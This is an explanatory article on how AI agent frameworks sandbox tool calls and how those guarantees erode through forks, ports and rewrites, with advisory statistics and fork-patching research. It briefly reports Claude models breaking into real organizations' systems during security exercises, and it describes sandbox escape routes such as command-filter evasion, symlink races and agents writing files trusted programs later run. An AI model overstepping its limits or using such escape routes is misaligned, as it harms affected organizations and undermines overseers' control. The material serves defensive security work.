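# Keeping an agent framework's sandbox guarantees when it is forked, ported or rewritten

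## What an agent sandbox is and how frameworks are copied

An agent framework is the software around a language model that turns the model's output into actions, such as running a command or editing a file. Examples include Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the terminal, and OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that people instruct through messaging apps. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven such systems, calls this layer the "harness" and defines it as everything in an agent except the model.

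A sandbox is any mechanism that limits what those actions can reach. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review article, describes it as a boundary on what the agent can read, write and modify, and most users would add network access. The boundary matters because nobody can fully predict a model's output. The model may make a mistake, or it may follow hostile instructions hidden in a web page or file, an attack called prompt injection.

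Developers often create a new framework by forking, porting or rewriting an old one. The old sandbox worked under certain conditions, which the new code may not meet.

### One tool call, from text to effect

When a user asks Gemini CLI to run a project's tests, the framework builds a prompt from the request, the conversation so far and a description of each tool available to the model. The model returns text, and the framework reads any part with a certain fixed structure as a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and its arguments. Google's *Shell tool (run_shell_command)* lists four arguments for the tool that runs commands: the exact command, an optional description for the user to read before confirming, an optional folder to run it in, and a switch for running it in the background.

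So far nothing on the machine has changed. The framework now checks the arguments and, in its default mode, asks the user to approve the call. Then it passes the command string to the system shell, which is PowerShell on Windows and bash elsewhere. The shell interprets the string and starts the test program. Without a sandbox, that program has all the rights of the user's account. The framework collects the output, appends it to the conversation and calls the model again. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes the same loop in OpenClaw and similar agents, where it runs until the model signals that the task is complete or the framework reaches its step limit.

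A sandbox has to act between a tool call and its effect. A rule in the prompt, such as "stay out of the home folder", is not a sandbox. Pirch and colleagues point out that only the model applies such guidance, and that later text in the conversation can override it.

An agent can also get out of its sandbox through tools other than the shell. A file-editing tool usually writes to disk from inside the framework's own process, so a limit on shell commands doesn't apply to it. Barbaste and colleagues count more than 35 tools in Gemini CLI and more than 100 in OpenClaw.

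### Kinds of sandbox, from shallow to deep

The shallowest kind is a filter on command text. The framework compares each command with a list before passing it to the shell. For example, a Gemini CLI user can allow commands that begin with `git` and block those that begin with `git push`. This takes little work, runs on any platform and will stop many honest mistakes, but it can't guarantee much more. Google warns that its blocking rules rest on "simple string matching", that people can easily get around them, and that the feature is "not a security mechanism"; it recommends listing the permitted commands instead. Blocking rules are easy to get around because a shell command is a small program, and many different programs have the same effect. OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, parses each command with a proper grammar and works out which files it would touch. Hermes, an agent from Nous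 Research, undoes common disguises before it compares a command with 47 dangerous patterns. Both still judge a command by its text before it runs, so they can't tell from a command like "run the tests" what the tests will do.

The next level of isolation is a restricted interpreter inside the framework's own process, which runs code but withholds some of the functions the code would normally have. These interpreters vary greatly in strength. Node.js, which runs many JavaScript programs, has a module that gives a piece of code its own global variables, but Node.js' *VM (executing JavaScript)* warns against running untrusted code in it. WebAssembly is much stronger because a program in this format can reach only the functions its host gives it. IronClaw, a security-minded alternative to OpenClaw, runs tools this way and lets them access only listed network addresses and files in the workspace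 (the folder in which the agent may work). Pirch and colleagues note that this restriction covers tools IronClaw calls directly, but not those it reaches through a separate tool server. An interpreter also cannot restrict ordinary programs such as compilers, which a coding agent needs all the time.

Operating-system restrictions cover ordinary programs because every program has to go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file or a network connection. The framework can have the kernel attach limits to a process before it starts, and any programs that process launches inherit them. The limits apply however the model writes the command. macOS offers Seatbelt for this, and the usual choices on Linux are Landlock and Bubblewrap. Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, uses Bubblewrap to give commands a read-only view of the disk, with write access to chosen folders and no network.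 It then makes a few sensitive folders read-only again, even when they are inside a writable folder, including the one that holds the project's version history.

The drawback is that each operating system needs its own mechanism and rules, and the rules can be coarse. *Sandlock* (2026), which proposes a tool of this kind, criticizes Bubblewrap for having no list of permitted network hosts. According to *Tracekit Box* (2026), Anthropic's reusable sandbox makes up for this with a proxy, an intermediary that filters traffic by domain name.

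A container, such as one run by Docker, gives a program its own file system, process list and network. OpenClaw's optional container profile is fairly strict. It provides no network access, makes the system disk read-only, and uses an ordinary user account with none of the special privileges Linux can grant. However, containers on one machine share its kernel, and *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for running agents on server clusters, concludes that a single kernel flaw is enough for a program to escape. One remedy is gVisor, which places a second kernel between the container and the real one and runs it as an ordinary program. This slows down programs that make many requests to the kernel, and *Sandlock* notes that it can also cause compatibility problems for build tools.

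This order is not a strict ranking. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) accepts that containers isolate less well than virtual machines but does not claim the same of Seatbelt, because that depends on the attacks considered. A carefully written Seatbelt policy may well isolate better than a container with the user's whole home folder mounted.

A virtual machine has its own kernel on simulated hardware. To reach the host, an attacker must break the program that does the simulating, which is a much smaller target than a full kernel. Virtual machines used to start too slowly for each task to have its own. Stripped-down versions, called microVMs, have largely solved this problem. *Tracekit Box* puts the start-up time of Firecracker, the microVM system that Amazon uses for its cloud functions, in the low hundreds of milliseconds, which is still a lot of overhead for a script that runs for fifty milliseconds.

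Even the deepest of these protects only what is outside it. Prasakis distinguishes the boundary with the host from the boundary with the network. A virtual machine with the project folder attached and an open network connection keeps the rest of the disk safe, but the agent can still send the whole project to a stranger. The University of Cambridge's *Docker Sandboxes for agentic AI* notes that even if the owner permits only certain network services, the agent can misuse those. The guide adds that isolation does not affect whether the agent's code is correct or safe to ship.

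Many agents run without a sandbox. Barbaste and colleagues list none for five of their eleven systems. Pi, one of the five, omits it on purpose because its developers argue that people would mistake a partial sandbox inside the process for a real security boundary. Including OpenClaw in the five is a little harsh, because OpenClaw's *The trust boundary* describes several optional sandboxes. However, they are off by default, and commands then run on the user's machine without a prompt. In an informal survey by Prasakis, fewer than 40% of 68 coding-agent users ran their agent in a sandbox.

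### Guarantees and the conditions behind them

A sandbox guarantee is a limit that a project states or its users rely on, such as "file tools write only inside the workspace". An invariant is a condition that must always hold for the guarantee to be true.

A phone's contacts app guarantees that a search for a name will find it if it is there. The search is fast because it looks at the middle of the list, discards the half that can't contain the name, and repeats. This works only while the list is in alphabetical order, and that order is the invariant. If the original programmer always inserted new contacts in the right place but never wrote down why, the order is an implicit invariant, meaning that the code relies on it but no document, type, check or test states it. A second programmer might then add a button that imports contacts from an old phone and puts them at the end of the list. The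 app wouldn't crash and the old tests would still pass, but searches would miss some names.

Sandboxes have similar conditions. Pirch and colleagues observe that a sandbox is effective only if every relevant effect passes through it. For example, a framework might use one function to start all programs, always in a container. The guarantee that commands run in the container then depends on the invariant that no other code starts a program. A contributor breaks this invariant by adding a tool that starts a program by calling the operating system directly, even though the container still works for everything else.

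Exceptions can also be deliberate. OpenClaw has a setting that lets commands run outside the sandbox even when sandboxing is on. OpenClaw's *Sandbox vs tool policy vs elevated* documents this exception by name, so someone who copies the project can at least find it.

### Four ways to reuse a framework

A fork is a separate line of development that starts from the original's code and history. Alibaba's Qwen Code, for example, is a fork of Gemini CLI. Because the two projects share a history, the fork's developers can merge later fixes from the original, as long as they keep watching for them and haven't changed the surrounding code too much.

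Developers can also copy single files, or a whole component, into a project with its own version history. Codex CLI, for example, includes a copy of Bubblewrap's source code and compiles it with the rest of its code. Developers can't tell from a copied file alone that the original has changed.

A port translates existing code to another language, library or platform. OpenCode, written in TypeScript, includes a port of the file-patching format from Codex CLI, which is written in Rust. A port can reproduce the logic line by line and still lose behavior that the original language or its libraries provided automatically.

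A rewrite implements the same functions without starting from the original's code. It can be hard to tell a rewrite from a port. Claw Code is a community project that rebuilt the architecture of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in Python and Rust after the source became public in March 2026. Its developers call it a clean-room version, meaning one written without copying the original's code, but Barbaste and colleagues describe it as a derivative of the exposed source. How much of the original's hidden knowledge carried over depends on what material the developers worked from.

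One project may take several of these routes at once, and code can pass through more than one project. In OpenCode, comments above the code that matches text for file edits credit Gemini CLI and another agent, Cline. The corresponding code in Hermes has the note "inspired by OpenCode".

### How common reuse is

OpenClaw is an agent that runs on the user's own machine, works with local files, shell commands, email and calendars, and gains new abilities through third-party add-ons called "skills". The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published it in November 2025, under another name. By May 2026 it had more than 360,000 stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks), the sixth most of any project on the site. Pirch and colleagues sort agents of this style into four groups: general-purpose assistants like OpenClaw itself, security-focused versions such as IronClaw, deliberately small ones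 such as Nanobot, and wrappers such as Nvidia's NemoClaw, which run an existing agent inside a more secure environment instead of implementing their own.

The best figures come from *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which collected 688 GitHub repositories of reusable software for building and running AI systems. Of these, 373 were for agent orchestration, the category that includes agent frameworks. Of all 688 projects, 124 dated from 2023, 262 from 2025, and 148 from the first quarter of 2026 alone. The peak month was February 2026, with 53 new agent orchestration projects. The researchers compared these 53 with OpenClaw and judged 36 to be similar, 9 partly similar and 8 dissimilar.

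The resemblance between the 36 projects and OpenClaw does not prove copying. The comparison did not measure how much code they share, and people who set out to build the same kind of assistant in the same month will arrive at similar features. Dong and colleagues compared the introductory pages of seven frameworks for training models and found a median similarity of 0.88, where 1 would mean identical, yet they did not consider the projects near-duplicates. The count of 36 could also miss some real copies, since the selection rules excluded mirrors, which are straight duplicates of another repository. GitHub showed about 47,700 forks of OpenClaw in early March 2026, but anyone can make a fork with one click, and many people never change a line afterwards. The number of serious derivatives is somewhere between 36 and 47,700, and probably nobody knows it. It seems safe to say that dozens of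 teams were building programs very similar to OpenClaw, whose code was free to read and reuse, within months of its release.

They could also read about its flaws. A CVE number publicly identifies a known vulnerability, and an advisory is a published notice that explains the flaw, the versions it affects and the fix. A severity score grades how serious the flaw is, usually from 0 to 10, with "high" and "critical" as the top bands. OpenClaw had more than 100 CVEs by May 2026, five of them critical. Dong and colleagues found that a flaw disclosed in one AI project often has a counterpart in another that does the same job.

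## Listing what the original sandbox guarantees and what it depends on

Before changing a framework, a developer should list its sandbox's guarantees. For each one, the list should include where the code enforces it, what must be true for that enforcement to work, who ensures those conditions hold, and what would show that they no longer do.

In Claude Code, for example, shell commands can write only to the current working folder and its subfolders, according to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*. The operating system enforces this limit. On Linux, enforcement depends on Bubblewrap, which the operator (the person who sets up and configures the agent) must install. If Bubblewrap is missing, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs the commands without a sandbox. That warning is the only sign of failure, and it may go unread on an unattended server. The operator can change a setting so that Claude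 Code fails closed, meaning it refuses to act when a protection is missing.

The entry for each presumption should name what makes it true, usually the framework, the operating system, the container settings or the operator, because developers easily assume that somebody else has taken care of it. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) describe two tests they ran in 2025 on proprietary agent products. The developers of one, a bug-fixing assistant, considered the company's cloud secure because it already hosted other applications, but from inside the agent's container the testers could reach storage with copies of other repositories registered with the assistant. The other product let users build their own agents. Its developers left out most restrictions because they expected users to add safeguards before putting an agent into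 production.

The question about signs of failure matters just as much. In September 2026 Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during security exercises. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The earliest incident happened in January 2026, but nobody noticed the open connection until July, when Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 test runs after OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own.

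Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the partner whose test environments it was using. It adds that carefully checking every route to the internet before the tests began would have helped expose the problem sooner. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concedes that the company had largely relied on one layer of defense, the configuration of the environment. Anthropic now asks partners to verify that configuration before every test. It also faults the models' conduct, but believes the incidents would not have happened if the isolation had worked. Anthropic does not attribute the failure to a fork or a port, but the case is relevant because two organizations that specialize in this work relied on a condition that neither had tested.

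### Where to look

Documentation is the quickest place to start. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* already covers part of the list, with a table of controls, what each one means and how people commonly misread it. It explains that approval prompts are only guardrails for the operator's intentions, and that strong boundaries have to come from the sandbox or the host. The design also assumes a single operator or a team whose members trust one another. Anyone who wants to offer a fork as a public hosted service should read about that assumption first.

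Developers can learn from commit messages, the notes attached to each change, that a supposed guarantee never existed. A commit to the docs of Clawdbot, as OpenClaw was then called, included a warning that the workspace was only the default folder and "not a hard sandbox". With the sandbox off, a tool that received a full path could reach the rest of the disk. A developer who knew only the word "workspace" would probably have assumed that tools were confined to that folder.

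For the code itself, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, suggest looking at each point where outside data enters and asking what an attacker could control, what privileged operation follows, and which component stands in between. They also used 229 OpenClaw advisories to write search rules for two code scanners, then tested the rules on 217 other advisories that they collected after finishing the rules. With the new rules, one scanner found 66.8% of the flaws, up from 21.7% with its general-purpose rules, and the other found 75.1%, up from 13.8%. Old advisories therefore seem to be a good guide to where the same project will have other flaws. The rules also flag a lot of harmless code, so someone has to check the results by hand.

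Tests record what the developers expected, which may be wrong. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) describes a test confirming that OpenClaw accepted Telegram group messages from senders whose usernames were on the operator's list. The test passed, but a Telegram user can give up a username, and someone else can then claim it. The fix removed matching by username and reversed the test, which now confirms that OpenClaw blocks such messages. Anyone who had used the old test suite as the specification for a rewrite would have copied the flaw and seen every test pass.

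Past advisories are most useful when read with the code that fixed the flaw. If a fix consists almost entirely of new checks, probably nothing enforced those conditions before. One fix to OpenClaw's container setup added 691 lines and removed 6.

Advisories mostly cover flaws in the code and miss many setup mistakes, which are easier to find in the issue tracker and user forums. *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) found 162 relevant posts among more than 25,000 on Reddit, and 180 concrete concerns among 358 security-labelled OpenClaw issues on GitHub. One Reddit post described an installation with an exposed control interface, the sandbox off and credentials in plain text. Each of these breaks a condition that OpenClaw leaves at least partly to the operator. The study did not check whether the reported weaknesses were exploitable, so its collection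 is more useful for finding conditions the sandbox depends on than for counting flaws.

### An example: "file tools write only inside the workspace"

This guarantee depends on at least five conditions. The entry should first specify which folder "workspace" means, which in OpenClaw depends on a setting. According to OpenClaw's *Sandboxing*, sandboxed tools by default use a separate folder made for the sandbox, and they can write to the agent's real workspace only if the operator chooses read-write access.

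A completed entry might look like this:

| Condition | Where the limit applies | Who makes it true | What would show its failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The code follows links before it checks the path | The function that checks paths | Framework | A test write through a link reaches a scratch folder outside the workspace |
| The tool writes the same file that it checked | The call that opens the file | Framework, or operating system | A test that changes the path between check and write ends up outside |
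| Every tool that writes goes through the check | Every place in the code that writes to disk | Framework | A code search finds a write that skips the check |
| The container exposes nothing beyond the workspace | The settings that start the container | Container settings, chosen by the operator | The running container has a folder that isn't on the expected list |
| No outside program later runs what the agent wrote | Usually nowhere in the framework | Operator, and the makers of the other programs | A log shows an outside program running or loading a file that the agent changed |

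A **symbolic link** is an entry in a folder that leads to another place on the disk, so a path can start in the workspace and end in the user's home folder. The framework has to follow all links before it checks whether the destination is inside the workspace. Suwansathit and colleagues attribute eight OpenClaw advisories in their February data to checks that ran before links were followed. The code also can't fully resolve a path to a file that doesn't exist yet. When an operator attaches extra folders to a container, OpenClaw handles this by resolving the nearest existing parent folder and then checking again.

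Even a correct check can be out of date by the time the tool writes. For example, a program that the agent left running in the background might replace a folder with a link between the check and the write. This is called a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. A framework can avoid it by opening the file once and using that open file for both the check and the write. Operating-system restrictions also help, because the kernel applies them when a program opens the file. Even a modest guarantee about file writes depends on isolation, access control and preventing flaws of this kind. These are the three subjects of *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review that describes the research on them as fragmented.

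**The list should include every tool that writes to disk.** Developers will think of the tools called "write" and "edit" but may forget those that download a file, unpack an archive or save a memory. One OpenClaw advisory in GitLab's database concerns the skill installer, which could write outside the folder intended for skills. Searching the code for every operation that writes to disk is therefore safer than going through the framework's list of tools. Claude Code's built-in file tools rely on a permission system that is separate from its sandbox, so a fork that kept the sandbox but simplified the permissions would lose the limit on those tools.

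What a sandbox covers can also depend on a setting that seems unrelated. In ZeroClaw, another agent framework, choosing full autonomy removes the approval prompts. ZeroClaw Labs notes that it also switches off the workspace limit, although the list of forbidden paths and the operating-system sandbox still apply.

If the tools run in a container, the guarantee depends on which host folders the container can access. OpenClaw warns that any extra folder an operator attaches bypasses the sandbox's file system. By default it blocks some dangerous folders, such as system folders and the usual locations of passwords and keys, but an operator can override several of its other restrictions on attached folders. OpenClaw also combines the folders attached for all agents with those attached for one agent, so reading only one of the two lists gives the wrong answer. The reliable way to find out which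 folders are attached is to inspect a running container.

**Programs outside the sandbox.** Even if all the conditions so far hold, the user can still be harmed, because other programs also read the workspace. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) presents seven findings on four coding agents (Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Google's Antigravity). It reports that in almost every case, the agent wrote something that a trusted program outside the sandbox would later run, load or treat as safe, so the agent did not need to break the sandbox directly.

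Such programs are a normal part of software development. A code editor reads the project's files to find out how to build and test it, and some of these files name programs to run. This was reasonable when only the developer and colleagues wrote them. But an agent that can write to the project folder can edit these files and so cause the editor to run other programs, even if the agent can't write anywhere else.

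Based on the researchers' summaries, only four of the seven findings clearly fit this description. The other three involved an operating-system profile that allowed too much by default, a list of safe commands that matched only the command's name, and a powerful background service that agents in three of the products could reach. The vendors fixed five of the seven. Google accepted the two in Antigravity as valid but downgraded them because it considered them hard to exploit. Cohen and colleagues do not trace any of the seven to a fork or a port, but their findings mean that a derivative could keep all the file-checking code and still lose the protection because people run it next to different programs.

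The later reader may also be the agent itself. OpenClaw's security policy treats the memory files in the workspace as trusted, on the grounds that anyone who can edit them is already a trusted operator. An agent with write access to its workspace can presumably edit them too, and will read them again in a later session.

The entry should record the purpose of the guarantee next to its literal wording. Users want the agent to leave the rest of their machine alone, and this last condition matters for that purpose, even though "file tools write only inside the workspace" remains true whatever other programs do.

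### What 470 advisories show about unstated conditions

The best evidence on where such conditions are easily missed comes from Suwansathit and colleagues, who studied 470 advisories filed against OpenClaw between January 31 and April 15, 2026. The first 73 came from a coordinated audit that ended in mid-February. Another 150 followed later that month, while the developers were still merging the earlier fixes, and 247 more came in March and April. The total is far higher than OpenClaw's hundred-odd CVEs because an advisory doesn't need a CVE number. The researchers sorted the advisories by attack surface, the part of the program an attacker could interact with, and compared the result with a February snapshot of 190 advisories.

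| Attack surface | What it covers | February | April | Share in April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway WebSocket Interface | Connections to the central control process | 40 | 121 | 25.7% |
| Channel Input Interface | Incoming messages from chat services | 35 | 119 | 25.3% |
| Exec Policy Engine | Filtering and approval of commands | 46 | 77 | 16.4% |
| Tool Dispatch Interface | The step from the model's decision to the tool, including file tools | 40 | 69 | 14.7% |
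| Container Boundary | The Docker sandbox and its settings | 17 | 39 | 8.3% |
| Plugin & Skill Distribution | Installation of add-ons | 7 | 28 | 6.0% |
| Agent Context Window | Text that the model reads | 5 | 11 | 2.3% |
| Host OS Interface | Shell, files and network of the user's machine | 0 | 3 | 0.6% |
| LLM Provider Interface | Connection to the model's provider | 0 | 2 | 0.4% |
| Inter-Agent Communication | Messages between agents | 0 | 1 | 0.2% |

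No row corresponds to the workspace guarantee. File tools come under tool dispatch, attached folders under the container boundary, and a flaw in an installer under plugins and skills. A developer looking for what has gone wrong with file writes has to check at least three rows.

The 77 advisories on command filtering are the clearest case of a shared unstated condition. According to Suwansathit and colleagues, the filter's design assumed that analyzing a command's text is enough to tell what it will do. In the first of their three examples, the shell joined pieces of text that the filter had treated as separate. In the second, a program bundled many tools and ran whichever one the command named, so an approval could cover far more than the operator intended. In the third, a program accepted shortened option names, but the filter compared only the full ones. The developers fixed all three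 by having the filter first work out what a command really means and refuse commands it can't interpret. The study attributes all 77 advisories to this assumption but demonstrates it for only these three, so some of the other 74 may have different causes.

The 39 advisories on the container boundary include 2 critical and 14 high-severity ones. OpenClaw's developers passed the container settings to Docker unchecked, as if only a trusted operator could have written them, but a malicious plugin or an agent with access to the configuration could also change them. Suwansathit and colleagues conclude that the isolation came entirely from Docker's defaults and that the framework did nothing to stop a setting from turning those defaults off. The 691-line repair mentioned earlier added checks on these settings. A fork from before the repair still relies on the assumption that only the operator can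 write them.

The two largest groups have less to do with the sandbox, but they show how a condition can go unenforced within a single project. OpenClaw connected to 15 messaging services, and the code for each had its own way of recognizing permitted senders. In the February data, 13 advisories concerned code that identified senders by a name they could change. Each service documented which identifier was permanent, but no shared code enforced its use.

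Suwansathit and colleagues find the same pattern throughout the framework, with trust decisions made separately at each call site, meaning each place in the code that invokes a given operation. They recommend shared checks at the boundaries between components instead. The code may therefore enforce a single limit in fifteen places, and the developer has to check all of them for the inventory. Checks that seem reasonable individually can also fail in combination. In one chain of flaws, an attacker could get from a tool call to running programs on the user's machine because no single check covered the whole path.

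Applying these proportions to other frameworks would be a mistake, because the counts depend on where researchers happened to look. Command filtering had the largest share in February, at 24.2%, but ranked third two months later, even though its count had risen by 31. The counts also depend on what the project accepts as a flaw. OpenClaw closes reports that consist only of prompt injection or that assume hostile users on one shared installation. Those could be the main problems for a derivative with a different kind of user, and OpenClaw's advisories would contain hardly anything about them.

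Differences in design matter even more. The gateway and the messaging channels account for 240 of the 470 advisories, and a coding agent that runs only in a terminal may have neither. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a comparison of coding agents' source code, found five that run all commands in Docker containers. Codex CLI uses operating-system restrictions, and mini-swe-agent runs each command as an ordinary process without a container.

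Similar projects often share flaws, so another project's advisories are useful for deciding what to check, but less useful for estimating risk. Someone who forks Codex CLI will learn little about Bubblewrap from the 39 container advisories, but they should still find out whether Codex CLI checks the settings it passes to Bubblewrap and who else can change those settings.

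## Supplying forks and copied files with security fixes

A list of guarantees describes the original framework as it was when someone wrote the list. The framework's developers will keep finding and fixing flaws, but a fork gets none of those fixes unless someone applies them to it.

A fork inherits a flaw if it is created after the flaw enters the original code and before the original's developers fix it. Once the fix is public, the fork has a one-day vulnerability, a publicly known flaw that has been fixed in one codebase but remains in another. Such flaws are convenient for attackers because the advisory and the fix together show where the mistake is.

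A fork's developers may not hear about a security fix in the original project. A project that uses another as a package lists it by name and version, and tools such as GitHub's Dependabot check that list against a database of known flaws. A fork contains the code itself, usually under a new name, so these tools find no entry for the original project to check.

*Did You Forkget It?* (Lefeuvre, Reux and colleagues, 2026) also describes a blind spot in the databases. Git, the version-control system most projects use, stores a project's history as commits, which are saved sets of changes linked to the commits they build on. Git computes a commit's identifier from its content and history, so a fork and its original share identifiers up to the point where they split and have different ones from then on. OSV, a large open database of vulnerabilities, downloads the repository that an advisory names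 and marks every commit as affected from the one that introduced the flaw up to the repair. It doesn't mark commits that exist only in a fork, so a developer who looks one up in OSV gets no warning and could easily assume the fork is safe.

One example is PANDA, a platform for analyzing programs that began as a fork of QEMU, which emulates whole computers. PANDA's developers have worked separately for more than a decade and have rarely taken commits from QEMU. PANDA inherited CVE-2019-13164, a high-severity flaw that had been in QEMU since the first commit of its Git history. QEMU's developers fixed the flaw, but the advisory named only QEMU, and nobody checked PANDA's own commits.

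### Tracing a repair through the shared history

Lefeuvre and colleagues search public forks all at once instead of one repository at a time. They use Software Heritage, an archive with about 5 billion commits from more than 400 million projects. The archive stores each commit only once, so projects with a shared history link to the same stored commits, even if they are hosted on different websites.

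The method begins with OSV's entries, which list the commits that introduced and fixed each flaw. For each flaw, a program starts at the introducing commit, finds every commit built on it in any project, and marks each one as patched or unpatched. A commit is patched if it is a known fix or has at least one patched parent. One patched parent is enough because a merge, a commit that combines separate lines of development, normally includes the changes from all the lines it combines. The program then checks the newest commit on each branch, called the head. A fork with an unpatched head may have a one-day vulnerability.

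In the following example, the original project has commits 1 to 5. Forks A, B and C start from commit 3, and D is a separate project that only copied a file.

| Commit | Parents | What the developer did | Mark | Is the flaw there? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Started the original | None | No |
| 2 | 1 | Added a file tool that checks paths before following links | Unpatched | Yes |
| 3 | 2 | Changed the help text | Unpatched | Yes |
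| 4 | 3 | Fixed the file tool | Patched | No |
| 5 | 4 | Added a new command | Patched | No |
| A1 | 3 | Gave the fork a new name | Unpatched | Yes |
| A2 | A1 and 5 | Merged the original's latest version | Patched | No |
| B1 | 3 | Typed in the fix by hand | Unpatched | No |
| C1 | 3 | Reorganized the file tool | Unpatched | Yes |
| C2 | C1 and 5 | Merged the latest version, but kept C1's file tool where the two conflicted | Patched | Yes |
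| D1 | None | Copied the file tool from commit 3 into a new project | None | Yes |

The method gets fork A right. A1 has only one parent, which is unpatched, and A2 becomes patched through commit 5.

B1 contains the fix, but commit 4 is not among its ancestors and OSV doesn't list B1 as a fix, so the program reports a flaw that is no longer there. The developer could have prevented this false alarm by copying commit 4 with Git's cherry-pick command and the option that records the original commit in the message. The copy gets a new identifier, but the program checks for that record. Copies without it can still have the same patch ID, a fingerprint of the change itself. The program could not yet compare patch IDs across the whole archive, so the researchers compared them separately for the forks they examined closely. Neither technique will recognize a fix that was written differently.

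The mistake in fork C is worse because it hides a flaw. The developer resolved a merge conflict by keeping the old code, but C2 still counts as patched because one of its parents is patched. Lefeuvre and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, which follows from OSV's own rules. The program never reaches D1 because project D shares no commits with the original.

### Why 2.2 million forks are not 2.2 million vulnerable products

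Lefeuvre and colleagues started from 7,162 repositories with known flaws and found 2.2 million forks with at least one presumably vulnerable commit that the original doesn't have. This figure covers the forks' whole history, so it includes forks whose developers have since fixed the flaws. About 1.7 million still had an unpatched head commit.

Most of these are probably personal copies that someone made to propose a change, rather than products. Of the 1.7 million, only 1,364 had more than 100 stars and more than 10 forks of their own. The median original had 5 potentially affected forks, but the mean was 432, so a few heavily forked projects must account for much of the total.

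Even in a fork with many users, "vulnerable" here means only that the program found no known fix. The researchers didn't test whether anyone could exploit the flaw, or whether the fork still ran the flawed code. A maintainer of Sony's fork of the Linux kernel told them that flaws specific to x86 processors don't affect the fork, even where the code is present, because it is for ARM processors.

To find out how often the program was right, the researchers looked at high-severity flaws in popular, active forks. They dropped every case where a file changed by the fix no longer existed in the fork, which removed more than 40% of the remaining cases. They also dropped database entries that didn't point to the exact fix, and cases where a matching patch ID showed that the fork already had the fix. This left 195 pairs of a fork and a flaw, from 41 forks. One researcher compared each fix with the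 fork's code, piece by piece. The fork lacked the fix in 135 pairs and had an equivalent one in the other 60, so the program's precision, the share of reported flaws that are real, was 0.69.

One fork accounts for 100 of the 195 pairs, and without it and one other outlier the precision is 0.60. Without the patch-ID check, the precision would have been only 0.41, and the count of 1.7 million was made without that check. In other words, developers had often copied the fix without leaving a note that a program could find.

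The researchers notified the maintainers of all the affected forks except a few that were explicitly deprecated or not meant for use. Of the 13 replies, 9 confirmed the flaw and 4 rejected it. This is a small sample, and maintainers who reply may not be typical. Sony's team fixed its two flaws within days. Most of the others who confirmed a flaw said they didn't have the people to deal with it.

The method also misses some derivatives, such as private forks and projects like D in the example. The researchers could not estimate how many real cases they missed. Their copy of the archive dates from May 2024, before OpenClaw existed, so the results are evidence about forks in general, but not direct evidence about current agent frameworks.

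### How long forks wait for a fix

Blockchain projects are a useful comparison because many are forks of Bitcoin or Ethereum and hold other people's money, which should give their maintainers a strong incentive to keep up with security fixes. *BlockScope* (Yi, Fang and colleagues, 2022) took 32 security fixes from Bitcoin and 6 from Ethereum and looked for the same flaws in 16 forks, comparing the code itself rather than its history. The tool found 101 flaws in 13 of the forks, and the researchers found another 9 by hand.

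Of these 110 flaws, 41 were already in the code when the fork began. Another 25 came in later, when the fork's developers copied newer commits from the original, and the remaining 44 built up over several commits. Those 25 show that copying new features from the original isn't enough to keep a fork safe. Dogecoin's developers, for instance, copied a Bitcoin commit that contained a flaw and then missed the fix.

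Yi and colleagues also measured how long forks took to release 138 past fixes. Six Bitcoin forks had enough of these to analyze. DigiByte kept pace with Bitcoin's own releases and Qtum came second, but the other four released fewer than 20% of the fixes within 200 days. Dash needed more than 800 days to release 80% of them. The Ethereum forks did better, releasing about half of the fixes within 100 days and more than 80% within 200, though this result is based on only six flaws.

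The true delays are probably longer, because these figures leave out any flaws the forks had not yet fixed. Five Bitcoin forks, including Dogecoin and Zcash, had made too few fixes for the researchers to measure a delay.

A CVE number seems to help get a flaw fixed in a fork. Dogecoin's developers quickly released a new version after fixing two flaws that had CVE numbers, but they only acknowledged others without numbers and left them on a to-do list. Yet Bitcoin had received only four CVEs in five years, so the researchers had to take most of their 32 fixes directly from its repository. A fork whose developers read only CVE advisories would have missed most of those fixes.

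### Two reference servers for the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard, introduced by Anthropic, for connecting agents to outside tools and data. An MCP server is a small program that provides such a connection, for example to a database. Anthropic published a collection of example servers, and two of them show what can happen to forks when developers stop maintaining the original.

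The sandbox guarantee of the server for Postgres, a widely used database, was that the agent could read the database but not change it. The server opened a read-only transaction before each query, and the database refuses all changes while such a transaction is open. The guarantee therefore depended on the transaction staying open until the whole query had finished, but the server's code did not ensure this. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) describes the repair, which makes the database accept only one statement per call and closes the connection afterwards so that changed settings don't carry over to the next user.

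The first version of the server, released in November 2024, contained the flaw, and a researcher reported it eight days later. Datadog Security Labs found the flaw independently and sent Anthropic a report with a finished patch on April 1, 2025. On April 9, Datadog offered the same patch to Zed Industries, a code editor company that maintained a public fork of the server. Zed released a repaired version that day. Anthropic repaired the code in its repository on May 29, seven weeks after Zed did, but archived the server the same day and never published a package with the repair.

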